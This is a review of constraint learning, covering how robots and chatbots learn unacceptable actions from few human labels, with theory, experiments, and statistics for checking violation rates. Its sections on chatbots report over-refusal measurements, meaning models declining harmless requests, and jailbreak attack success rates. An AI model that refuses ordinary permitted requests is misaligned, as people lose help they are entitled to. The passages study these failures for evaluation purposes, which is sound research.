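# How few hand-labelled examples can teach a machine which actions are unacceptable

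## What is learned, from which labels, and how the labels are counted

Constraint learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a system can learn from human examples what it must not do. The examples may be recordings of careful driving, pictures of spilled drinks, presses of a stop button, or dangerous questions paired with refusals. Roboticists need these methods for machines that work near people, and developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, need them to teach models which requests to refuse. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so both groups want to know how little of it they need. Published answers range from one example to many thousands, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the studies count different things.

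### Rewards and constraints

A reward is a numerical score for what a system should pursue, such as reaching a destination quickly. A constraint is a rule that marks some actions or states as unacceptable whatever reward they bring, and the unsafe set is everything the rule forbids. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) represents a constraint as a set of situation-action pairs removed from the system's options. For example, a general model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the constraint removes speeds above that, however much time they would save.

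Even a penalty large enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour may not do the same job as a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a small example. A short path earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the expert always takes the detour. One learner concludes that some spot on the short path is forbidden. Another concludes that the spot carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers the short path's total to 8.5. Both learners now take the detour, as the expert does. If the detour's reward then falls to 8, the learner with the penalty switches to the short path, while the learner with the constraint still takes the detour.

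Choosing a better number may not solve the problem. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, proved that in some problems every reward a learner could infer from the expert also makes an unsafe plan optimal. Suppose a rule lets a delivery robot use a crowded corridor on at most half its trips, and the expert therefore uses it on exactly half. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must value the corridor and the detour equally, so using the corridor on every trip, which breaks the rule, is also optimal.

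The corridor rule is a soft constraint as Liu and colleagues define it. It limits an average, so it allows single violations, whereas a hard constraint allows none. Scobee and Sastry consider a hard constraint more natural for requirements such as not hitting pedestrians.

### Why people teach constraints by example

Some constraints have a simple form. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a paper on caregiving robots, gives the rule for a robot cutting with a knife as h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) = dist(robot, human) − d_min and x describes the scene. The hard part is choosing the minimum distance, d_min.

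Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people, who pressed a button when it had come as close as they found comfortable. With the robot's arms down, four in five stops came at 0.88 m or nearer. With its arms stretched forward, four in five came at 1.47 m or nearer. Part of the difference arises because distance was measured from the centre of the robot, and the outstretched hands were 45 cm closer to the person. Still, one fixed radius would have been wrong for at least one posture of the same robot. The participants came from a single university community and were 25 years old on average, so the figures may not apply to patients in a care home. As Gao and colleagues point out, industrial safety standards do not supply a comfortable distance either, because they deal with physical hazards, and a physically harmless approach can still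 be unacceptable to the person.

Distance-based rules are often too conservative for tight workspaces that robots share with people, according to *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026). The right distance also depends on what the robot is holding, since most people would want more room from a knife than from an empty cereal box. A person can make these distinctions on sight but would struggle to list them all in advance.

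Requests to a chatbot raise the same difficulty. A model should decline to explain how to break into a house. A rule against the words "break into" would block that request, but it would also block a question about how to break into publishing, and it would miss a request for burglary advice that used other words.

A language model has already learned a good deal before it is given such questions. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and so learns much about burglary and what people think of it. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a far smaller set of requests and suitable answers. Fine-tuning for helpfulness alone does not produce refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, read 50 replies to malicious instructions from a model fine-tuned only for helpfulness and found 44 of them unsafe.

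Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and add a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers. From outside, a block by the guard model can look like a refusal by the main model, so researchers have to record the two separately to tell which component has learned the constraint. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which put 7,664 prompts to six commercial models, logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals written by the models.

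### What people can supply

The easiest input to collect is often a safe demonstration, a recording of someone doing a task without breaking the constraint. The learner has to infer the constraint from it. Scobee and Sastry's method first estimates what a person with no constraint would probably do, then looks for the prohibition that rules out as much of that behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. They tried it on recordings of people walking round an obstacle. The method can't determine whether a place that offers no advantage is forbidden, because people would stay away from it with or without a rule.

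Labelled failures show directly which states are unsafe. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses them to help a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A spill is hard to define in terms of joint angles but easy to recognise in a picture, so a classifier is trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. A second step then works backwards to find the moments from which a spill is unavoidable. This method requires someone to produce or simulate failures, which is acceptable when the failure is spilled sweets but much less so when a robot is holding a knife near someone's face.

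An intervention, such as the button press in the study by Gao and colleagues, marks the limit of what a person will accept along one particular path. Liu and colleagues note that interventions also work when people cannot operate the machine well enough to demonstrate anything. But a button press does not show why the person intervened, and a learner may mistake mild unease for danger.

Ranking takes less effort from people. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from demonstrations ranked by preference. A ranking alone doesn't set a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable runs, because the best of five may still be unacceptable, or the worst may be fine.

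Language models usually learn what is unacceptable from refusal examples, each of which pairs a harmful request with an answer that declines it. Each example shows the model one request to refuse and a way to refuse it, but not where refusing should stop. Training only on refusals therefore does little to teach a model to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

A written policy covers many cases in a sentence ("explain how locks work, but do not help anyone open a lock that is not theirs"), but readers must decide how its terms apply. Developers can have a model generate a large set of training examples from such a policy or from a few human examples. The number of training examples then no longer measures how much people contributed.

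### Two ways to be wrong

A learned constraint can permit unacceptable actions or forbid acceptable ones. Either error is easy to avoid alone. For example, a robot that never moves will not hit anyone, and a chatbot that refuses every request will not help a burglar. A constraint learned from a small set of labels therefore has to keep both errors low.

In robotics the distinction is clearest in a safety filter, a program that checks each action a robot proposes and substitutes a cautious backup if the action looks dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) records the share of hazardous actions that a filter accepts and the share of safe actions that it refuses, and proves a limit on how far both can be reduced. Suppose the filter sorts situations into groups and makes one decision for each group. If 30 of 100 safe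 actions fall into groups that also contain a hazard, a filter that accepts no hazard must refuse at least those 30. More labels will not help while the groups stay the same, because the filter still cannot distinguish safe actions from hazardous ones within a group.

For language models, researchers usually measure the first error as the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many of these attacks are plain questions. The second error is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with questions such as where one can shoot a photo.

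Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. These are four of their results on OR-Bench, a collection of test requests:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

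The two rates were practically uncorrelated across all 21 models (r = −0.03). A model that refuses a lot may still be unsafe, as Airavata is. But the correlation is across finished models from different developers, so it doesn't show whether extra refusal training makes any one model refuse more harmless requests.

Training methods with similar attack success rates can differ widely in how often the resulting models refuse harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two such methods on 1,000 harmless prompts that earlier models tended to refuse. The original model refused 53% of these prompts, compared with 66% after one method and 99% after the other.

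The rates also depend on how a study measures them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the meaning of "attack success rate" varies between studies and even within them. Some researchers try each request once, while others try it many times and count a success if any attempt works. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that 90 attempts raise the rate for the same model from 1% to about 60%.

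A person or, more often, another model must also decide what counts as a refusal. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals on a five-step scale, from a direct answer through partial help to a lecture that ends the conversation. Most studies reduce that range to yes or no, though some answers fit neither well. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models often responded to worrying requests by pointing the user to sources of support. The automatic classifier counted these replies as engaging with the request, although they gave no harmful help. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judge models largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance, so small differences in attack success between studies deserve little weight.

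### Three numbers behind "a few examples"

A claim that a system learned from little data can refer to the number of training examples, the number of human labels behind them, or the size of the pool they were picked from. Here, a human label is one judgement by a person about whether an action, state, request or answer is acceptable. The label budget is the total number of human labels a method uses, including those used to select and check examples.

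A large number of training examples can require little human effort. For one simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues had up to 200,000 labelled observations (2,000 runs of at most 100 steps), all labelled by the simulator. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, needed to film only seven videos of a person moving objects safely around a table, each 30 seconds to two minutes long. Their software cut the videos into many movements and drew up to 100 training pairs from each movement. Most of the ability to handle new objects came from a large pretrained model, which the video count does not reflect.

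In other studies, the small number is the size of the training set. Bianchi and colleagues trained on between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The questions came from a larger collection that people had written while trying to provoke a model. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals that a model had lost by training it on one refusal example, which an algorithm selected from 256 candidates.

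Mootz and colleagues hold back n labelled hazards from training and use them to set their filter's threshold. n must be at least 1/δ − 1 to guarantee that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ, so a 5% bound takes 19 labelled hazards and a 1% bound takes 99. A simulation can generate these easily, but when only a person can recognise the failure, they should be counted as hand labels.

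Different ways of counting labels can give very different numbers, as an invented example shows. A chain of pharmacies wants its chatbot to decline requests for help in getting prescription drugs without a prescription. A pharmacist labels 300 customer messages as acceptable or unacceptable to answer, and 60 are unacceptable. A language model drafts a refusal for each of the 60, and the pharmacist checks the drafts, which adds 60 labels. An engineer then fine-tunes 60 copies of the chatbot, each on a single refusal example, and compares them on 100 new messages to choose the best one to put into service. Two pharmacists label each of the new messages, because labellers often disagree about such cases, and this adds 200 labels.

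The company can truthfully announce that one example was enough, but it chose that example from a pool of sixty candidates, with a label budget of 560. How misleading the announcement is depends on how well the other fifty-nine copies did. If nearly all of them did as well as the winner, almost any refusal would have worked, and another pharmacy could pick one at random and skip the search. If only two or three did, the result depended on finding the right example, which took hundreds of judgements.

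## What theory says a few examples can determine

A safe demonstration shows that the states it passes through are allowed. It gives no direct evidence about unvisited states, so many different sets of unsafe states are consistent with the same demonstrations. Examples labelled unsafe can narrow the possibilities, and so can further assumptions about the demonstrator. How much each one narrows them is a mathematical question with fairly exact answers for simple constraints.

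### Many unsafe sets fit the same demonstrations

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible sets of unsafe cells for a robot on a 25-cell grid. Any cell may be forbidden, so there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets. The first safe demonstration showed that seven cells were safe, which left 262,144 sets. After four demonstrations the robot had still not entered eight cells, so 256 sets remained.

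To narrow the 256 sets, Chou and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator takes the best permitted route by a measure the learner knows, in this case distance. Any shorter route to the same goal must then break the rule somewhere. Adding these inferred violations cut the 256 sets to three, which differ only in whether they forbid one, the other or both of two cells. No further demonstration can separate the three, because every shortcut that would reveal something about one cell also runs through the other.

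An inferred violation is often weak evidence, because it shows only that at least one cell on the shortcut is forbidden. If the shortcut crosses ten unknown cells, the violation rules out just one of the 1,024 combinations of allowed and forbidden cells, the one in which all ten are allowed. If the shortcut differs from the demonstration in a single cell, the violation rules out half the combinations. Chou and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts that change only a small piece of a demonstration.

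They also proved that this method can show states to be unsafe only if they lie in an outer layer of the unsafe set, no thicker than the distance the robot can cover in one step. A route through the middle of a forbidden zone also crosses its edge, and that crossing is enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed away. Suppose a robot moves at most 10 cm per step and always walks round a certain square metre of floor. At best, an observer can establish that the outer 10 cm of the square is forbidden. That robot doesn't need to know whether the interior is forbidden too, because it can't get there without stepping on the outer ring. But a robot with a longer stride could step over the ring and land inside, and the demonstrations can't establish whether that is safe.

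Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that if two constraints differ only in places the expert never goes, there is no clear way to choose between them. Identifying a constraint exactly takes a distinct optimal expert for every pair of a state and an action. On a grid of 25 cells with eight possible moves from each, that is 200 experts, each pursuing a different goal.

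Kim and colleagues think exact recovery is the wrong aim, since a robot needs the right answer only where its tasks take it. If the tasks come at random from a fixed collection, the number of tasks that is enough to judge every candidate constraint accurately grows in proportion to

(T² / ε²) × log(M / δ),

where T is the length of a task, ε the tolerated error, M the number of candidate constraints and δ the chance of failure. Doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of tasks, while halving the tolerated error quadruples the total. The guarantee is an average over that collection of tasks, so it does not cover a new kind of task.

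When several unsafe sets still fit the examples, most methods choose one by a built-in preference. Liu and colleagues describe one common preference, which is to choose the simplest constraint that explains the behaviour. This may be sensible, but it determines how the learner treats coverage gaps, the situations that no labelled example resembles closely enough to settle. A learner that prefers the smallest unsafe set will allow whatever the demonstrator had no reason to avoid.

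### Allowing only mixtures of what people demonstrated

Lindner and colleagues chose the opposite default, which is to forbid whatever the demonstrations do not show to be safe. Their method summarises each way of behaving, or policy, by its feature expectations. These are expected totals of measurable quantities, such as the minutes per trip that a hospital delivery robot spends in each of two busy wards. In symbols,

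f(π) = E[Σ γ^t f(s_t, a_t)],

where π is the policy, f(s_t, a_t) lists the features at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. A constraint is a limit on some weighted sum of these totals.

Suppose a robot follows one safe policy on 30% of its trips and another on the remaining 70%. Its expected cost is 30% of the first policy's cost plus 70% of the second's. If neither exceeds the limit, the mixture can't exceed it either. The possible mixtures fill the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points that represent them. These mixtures stay within the limit even if the demonstrators were inefficient, as long as they were safe.

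Mixing applies to whole trips, so a driver who passes a tree on the left on some days and on the right on others never hits it. But if the only feature were the car's sideways position, hitting the tree would have the same average as the mixture, and the hull would include it. The theorem does not apply to that case, because a collision is not a weighted sum of sideways positions. Someone still has to choose features whose weighted sum expresses the constraint, and the number of demonstrations does not include that work.

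Suppose the hospital's rule is that the robot may spend at most 5 minutes per trip in the two wards together, so x + y ≤ 5. Three safe demonstrations have averages of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their hull is the triangle where x + y ≤ 4, with an area of 8. The true safe region has an area of 12.5, so the demonstrations certify 64% of it. A policy at (2.4, 2.4) totals 4.8 minutes and obeys the rule, but the hull excludes it. What another demonstration adds depends on where it falls:

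| Added demonstrations | Share of the safe region certified |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| (1, 1) | 64% |
| (2.4, 2.4) | 77% |
| (5, 0) | 80% |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 100% |

A thousand more demonstrations inside the triangle would add nothing, whereas two at the right corners complete the region.

The policy (2.4, 2.4) is acceptable at the hospital, but excluding it is the right inference from the three demonstrations, because a limit of 4 minutes would fit them just as well and would forbid it. Lindner and colleagues proved that for every policy outside the hull, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. No method can therefore guarantee that more behaviour is safe without a further assumption. The guarantee requires restricting the learner to mixtures of old behaviour, and Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may do very badly on a new task.

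Replacing the limit with a penalty can cause another problem when tasks differ. Suppose the corridor that a delivery robot may use on at most half its trips saves two minutes on one task and five on another. To reproduce an expert who uses it on exactly half the trips in both tasks, the penalty would have to equal two minutes on the first and five on the second. If the penalty is two minutes for both, the robot takes the corridor on every trip of the second task and breaks the rule, while a penalty of five keeps it from ever using the corridor on the first. Lindner and colleagues proved that a single penalty that works across tasks may not exist, even when the learner knows the reward for each task.

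### How many demonstrations the hull needs

The hull is safe from the first demonstration, but it may be too small to be useful. Lindner and colleagues measure this with regret, the difference in reward between the best safe policy and the best policy inside the hull. If both the rewards and the limits are weighted sums of the features, some corner of the safe region is always a best policy. Regret is therefore zero once the demonstrations include the corner that is best for the new task.

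Let N be the number of corners. Their theorem is that the chance of any regret is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. For δ = 0.1 that is 101 demonstrations with three corners and about 1,060 with 20.

These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer demonstrations would do. The proof adds up, over all corners, the chance that a new task needs a corner that none of the k demonstrations has shown. If a task needs a given corner with probability p, this chance is p(1 − p)^k. It is small for rare corners, because tasks seldom need them, and for common ones, because the demonstrations have usually shown them. It is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). Using that value for every corner shows that 11 demonstrations are enough for three corners and 74 for 20, under the same assumptions.

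The bound is loose, but its assumptions matter more. Every demonstrator must be exactly optimal, and future tasks must come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The number of corners can also grow quickly, roughly as n^⌊d/2⌋ for n limits and d features. Ten limits on six features may produce about 1,000 corners, for which the theorem gives a bound of about 92,000 demonstrations.

The bound for imperfect demonstrators, who choose better policies more often than worse ones, is weaker still. For three corners, two features, γ = 0.9 and a rationality setting of 1, it is more than a billion demonstrations. The bound rises as the demonstrators get better, which suggests it reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

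A "demonstration" in these theorems is also a policy whose averages the learner knows exactly, but one recording is not enough to determine those averages. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for the number of recordings needed to estimate them. With one limit, two features, γ = 0.9 and 101 policies, the formula gives about 6,900 recordings per policy, or about 700,000 in all, for 90% confidence that the cost exceeds its limit by no more than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. In their driving simulation, about 200 demonstrations were enough for good performance, so the theory is a poor guide to how many a real project needs, though it is more helpful for choosing which ones to collect.

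### What unsafe labels add

Computer scientists have studied the same difficulty since the 1960s as the problem of learning from positive examples only. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a problem in which the learner sees examples only of allowed cases but is judged on both allowed and forbidden ones. The rule "allow everything" fits any such sample, however large.

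The cautious method is to accept a case only if every candidate rule that fits the examples allows it. When the candidate rules are straight-line limits, like the hospital's, the accepted cases form the convex hull of the acceptable examples. The method never permits a forbidden case if the true rule is among the candidates. The number of safe cases it refuses depends on the form of the rule.

A machine can easily learn a speed limit by taking the highest speed among its safe examples. With 59 random safe examples, there is at least a 95% chance that this limit refuses fewer than 5% of safe cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the rule has two separate thresholds, such as one for speed and one for the weight of the load, 146 examples are enough for the same guarantee.

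But if the rule trades one quantity off against another, as the ward rule does, no number of safe examples is enough in general. For example, the cases might be points on a circle, with a straight line separating the forbidden ones from the rest. However many safe examples the learner has, there are gaps between them, and a line could separate any one gap from the rest of the circle. Half of all the cases the learner meets could lie in one gap and be forbidden, so a learner that treats gaps as safe could wrongly allow them all. If it treats gaps as unsafe, it will refuse nearly every safe case that is not already in the sample. A sample that included labelled unsafe cases would soon contain one from such a gap, showing which gap is forbidden.

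The general result uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in a plane. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning when the learner gets both safe and unsafe labels. When it gets only safe labels, Ben-David and colleagues explain, the family of all intersections of the rules must also have a finite VC dimension. Intersections of straight-line limits are polygons with any number of sides. These can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) shows that this obstacle remains even if safe cases are sure to make up a minimum share of the data.

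The zero-regret theorem is consistent with this because Lindner and colleagues assume optimal demonstrators, who go right up to the limit whenever doing so increases their reward and so reveal where it is. Ordinary careful people may stop well short of the limit, in which case their recordings give much less information about it.

Unlabelled cases can also help, since they show what the learner will meet. According to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), no number of positive examples can replace unlabelled cases for some families of rules. Chatbot developers are well placed to use unlabelled cases, since they usually have far more unlabelled requests than labelled ones.

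Another remedy is to let the learner ask whether particular points are allowed. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) proved in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that adding such questions makes straight-line limits learnable from safe examples. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

That proof relies on features that vary continuously. Suppose a chatbot's developers instead describe requests by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention a weapon. These features have about a million combinations, and a rule based on a weighted score can forbid any one of them while allowing all the others. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner that must never permit a forbidden case can't learn such rules from a manageable number of examples and questions. If it may permit a few, ordinary safe and unsafe labels are enough, because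 the VC dimension of these rules is only 21. In this setting, a small set of labels can therefore support the claim that a model rarely answers forbidden requests, but not that it never does.

The same mathematics applies with the labels swapped when a model is trained on refusal examples, where harmless requests with answers have the same role as unsafe labels for a robot. All of these results also assume that the labels are correct, but when annotators disagree, some of the labels must be wrong.

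### What it costs to check

Someone has to check that a learned constraint works, however few examples it took to learn. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 tests without a violation support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n tests without a violation is approximately 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to tests of language models. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies it to a failure rate of one in a billion.

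| Violation rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

If one of the tests turns up a violation, the number of tests needed rises from 299 to 473. If people judge the answers, these tests count as hand-labelled examples too, and they will make up most of the labels for a model trained on a handful of refusal examples.

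Random tests are an inefficient way to look for rare failures. Kaur compares them with a campaign of attacks that draws harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts takes about 4,400 harmless answers, with no harmful ones, when the test is meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about a model's safety, however high its success rate.

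The arithmetic also depends on the tests being independent and resembling the requests the model will receive in use. Suppose 300 tests consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together. They then count as only 30 independent tests, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. It also points out that a reported rate of 0% does not establish that no violations occurred, unless the report gives the number of tests and how it rounded. For example, four violations in 1,000 tests is a rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

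The pharmacy chain described earlier chose its chatbot from 60 copies by testing them on 100 new messages. If a fifth of those messages were unacceptable to answer, as in the first batch, only 20 tested whether a copy refuses when it should. A perfect score on those 20 rules out only violation rates above about 14%, and only for a copy picked in advance. The company instead picked the best of 60, and among that many copies a bad one may do well by luck. To choose among 60 copies and claim a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the company would need 706 unacceptable messages, and the chosen copy would have to refuse them all.

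### What the theorems leave open about pretrained models

The learning theorems start from a known family of candidate rules, but nobody can write down that family for a language model. With M candidates, (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε labelled examples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that any candidate that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. The obvious way to count the candidates is to include every possible setting of the model's parameters. For a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters and an error rate of 1%, the formula then gives an absurd answer of about 8 trillion examples. Yet Zhang, He and colleagues used only one example to restore a model's lost refusals.

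The formula gives a number of examples that is enough even in the worst case, and a pretrained model is far from the worst case. If pretraining had in effect narrowed the candidate rules to 1,000, the same formula would give 991 examples at 95% confidence. If it had left only two, one labelled request on which they differ would be enough to choose between them. One refusal example may work by selecting a rule that the model has already learned, but the formula can't show that it does, or that the selected rule is the one the developers wanted.

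Researchers have tried to account for this head start mathematically. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that classical bounds for large language models are often vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing useful. The paper obtains meaningful bounds from little data by starting with a more informative estimate of which prompts are plausible. Its bounds apply to choosing a prompt, the written instructions given to a model, which is a much smaller problem than retraining the model's weights.

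Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that worst-case bounds do not explain why large networks do well on natural data. The bounds also do not cover deliberate attacks, changes in the kind of input, or transfer from one task to another. Refusal training depends on transfer because it draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

The figure of 299 tests does carry over to pretrained models, because it does not depend on how a model learned or how many refusal examples it was given. But it applies only to requests drawn at random from some source, so it does not cover a person who keeps rewording a question until the model answers.

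## Robot experiments with safe demonstrations only

Inferring that an avoided short cut is forbidden requires assumptions about the demonstrator. Suppose a courier always walks round a courtyard, although cutting across it would save a minute. If the courier wants to save time, knows about the short cut and could physically take it, the courtyard is probably off limits. If any of those assumptions is wrong, the learner may infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. Roboticists have built working programs that use this reasoning, mostly in simulation, and the results depend heavily on how well the assumptions hold.

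### Generating cheaper routes

On the 25-cell grid described earlier, Chou and colleagues could list every shorter route. For larger problems, their 2018 method searches for short cuts. It changes a demonstration by a random amount in a random direction, and keeps the new route if it is more efficient, reaches the same goal and is physically possible for the robot. Repeating this produces a large collection of short cuts, which the learner treats as violations, as it did on the grid.

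One demonstration was enough when the constraint depended on a single quantity that the researchers had named in advance. A simulated robot crossing hilly ground had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner was told that the constraint depended on steepness and was given a map of the slopes, divided into about 30 bands. It recovered the limit exactly from one route.

The demonstrator's goal also affects what the learner can find. If demonstrators want the shortest path, the learner can't confirm that the ground just inside a long straight edge of a forbidden area is off limits, because no route shorter than the demonstrated one enters only that ground.

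A grid becomes unmanageable for robots with many moving parts. Dividing the range of each joint into ten parts gives a seven-joint arm ten million cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) therefore describes the unsafe set by a formula, such as a box whose edges the learner must find. The paper applies this method to a seven-joint arm, a quadrotor and a pushing task. If the shape is known, the learner can classify places that no route visited, because a box that contains two points also contains everything on the line between them. If the shape is unknown, the learner adds boxes until they explain why the demonstrator rejected every more efficient route. The learner can never confirm from the data that it has added enough boxes, because there may be a forbidden area that no demonstrator had any reason to approach.

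### Finding where the rule made a difference

A learner can also check the demonstration itself for signs that the demonstrator was constrained. Suppose a robot should stop as near as possible to a shelf 10 m down an aisle, which means minimising (x − 10)², where x is its stopping point in metres. It stops at 7 m. Going slightly further would have reduced (x − 10)², so if the robot acts optimally, it must have reached a limit.

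The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations for the best solution to a constrained problem, make this precise. For a limit x ≤ θ, they include

2(x − 10) + λ = 0,  λ ≥ 0,  λ(x − θ) = 0,

where λ measures how strongly the limit holds the robot back. At x = 7 the first equation gives λ = 6. Since λ is not zero, the last equation requires θ = 7. If the shelf had been at 5 m, the robot would have stopped there, λ would have been zero, and any limit of 5 m or more would fit. A demonstration therefore reveals the limit only if the demonstrator runs up against it.

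A robot may also stop at 7 m because its wheels slip, so the full equations include terms for how the robot moves. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) says that methods based on KKT conditions typically need little data. But these methods usually require exact equations of motion and a formula for the constraint with only a few numbers missing.

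### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning needs neither of these, but it usually needs a simulator where a program can practise. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) credits Malik and colleagues with extending the approach from discrete problems to continuous movement in 2021.

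The program first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible with no constraint, so the policy takes every short cut. A classifier then compares the states that the policy visits with those that the expert visits, and marks the ones that only the policy visits. The program retrains the policy to avoid the marked states, the new policy finds other short cuts, and the cycle repeats. In the version by Kim and colleagues, each round chooses the constraint c that maximises

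J(π, c) − J(π_E, c),

where J is the total cost that c assigns to a policy's behaviour, π is the learner's policy and π_E is the expert's.

This can go wrong if the policy explores widely. It eventually visits everything the expert did not, and the classifier labels all of it unacceptable. The learned constraint reproduces the expert's behaviour on that task but blocks most other tasks.

In 2023 Kim and colleagues tried to solve this by learning one constraint from several tasks at once. They put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The learner had demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal, but never practised in a maze that contained the real walls. A constraint learned from a single task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint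 for each task and then combining them, by average or maximum, also failed, understandably, since each constraint marks the other tasks' routes as likely to be unsafe. Training one constraint on all the demonstrations recovered the walls approximately, because the ten tasks together covered the maze.

### Counterfactual KKT

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually breaks the rule many times during training, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. ICSDICE, a 2024 method, replaces the practice runs with a fixed set of old recordings, but some of those may have to come from unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues designed Counterfactual KKT to learn a constraint from safe demonstrations alone, without known equations of motion.

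They first tested a simpler version in which the form of the constraint was known and a single number was missing. The program learned how each robot moves from one demonstration, then used the KKT conditions to find the number:

| Simulated robot | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
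| BlockedAnt | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The values for the swimmer and the quadcopter are squared distances from an obstacle whose centre the program was given. For the other two robots, the value is the furthest back they may go. Both methods missed the ant's limit by about 1, with KKT forbidding a strip of safe ground and ICSDICE permitting a strip of forbidden ground.

When the form of the constraint is unknown, the program makes its own examples of violations:

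1. A neural network learns from the demonstrations to predict the robot's next state from its current state and command.
2. The program takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, alters the commands at random in 64 ways, and predicts where each version would lead.
3. It adds up the reward for each version, including an estimate of the reward still to come. Without that estimate, a robot that sprints and then falls over might look successful.
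4. It keeps the versions that beat the demonstrated commands and treats them as violations.
5. A second network learns to separate these synthetic violations from the demonstrations, with the KKT conditions helping to place the boundary.

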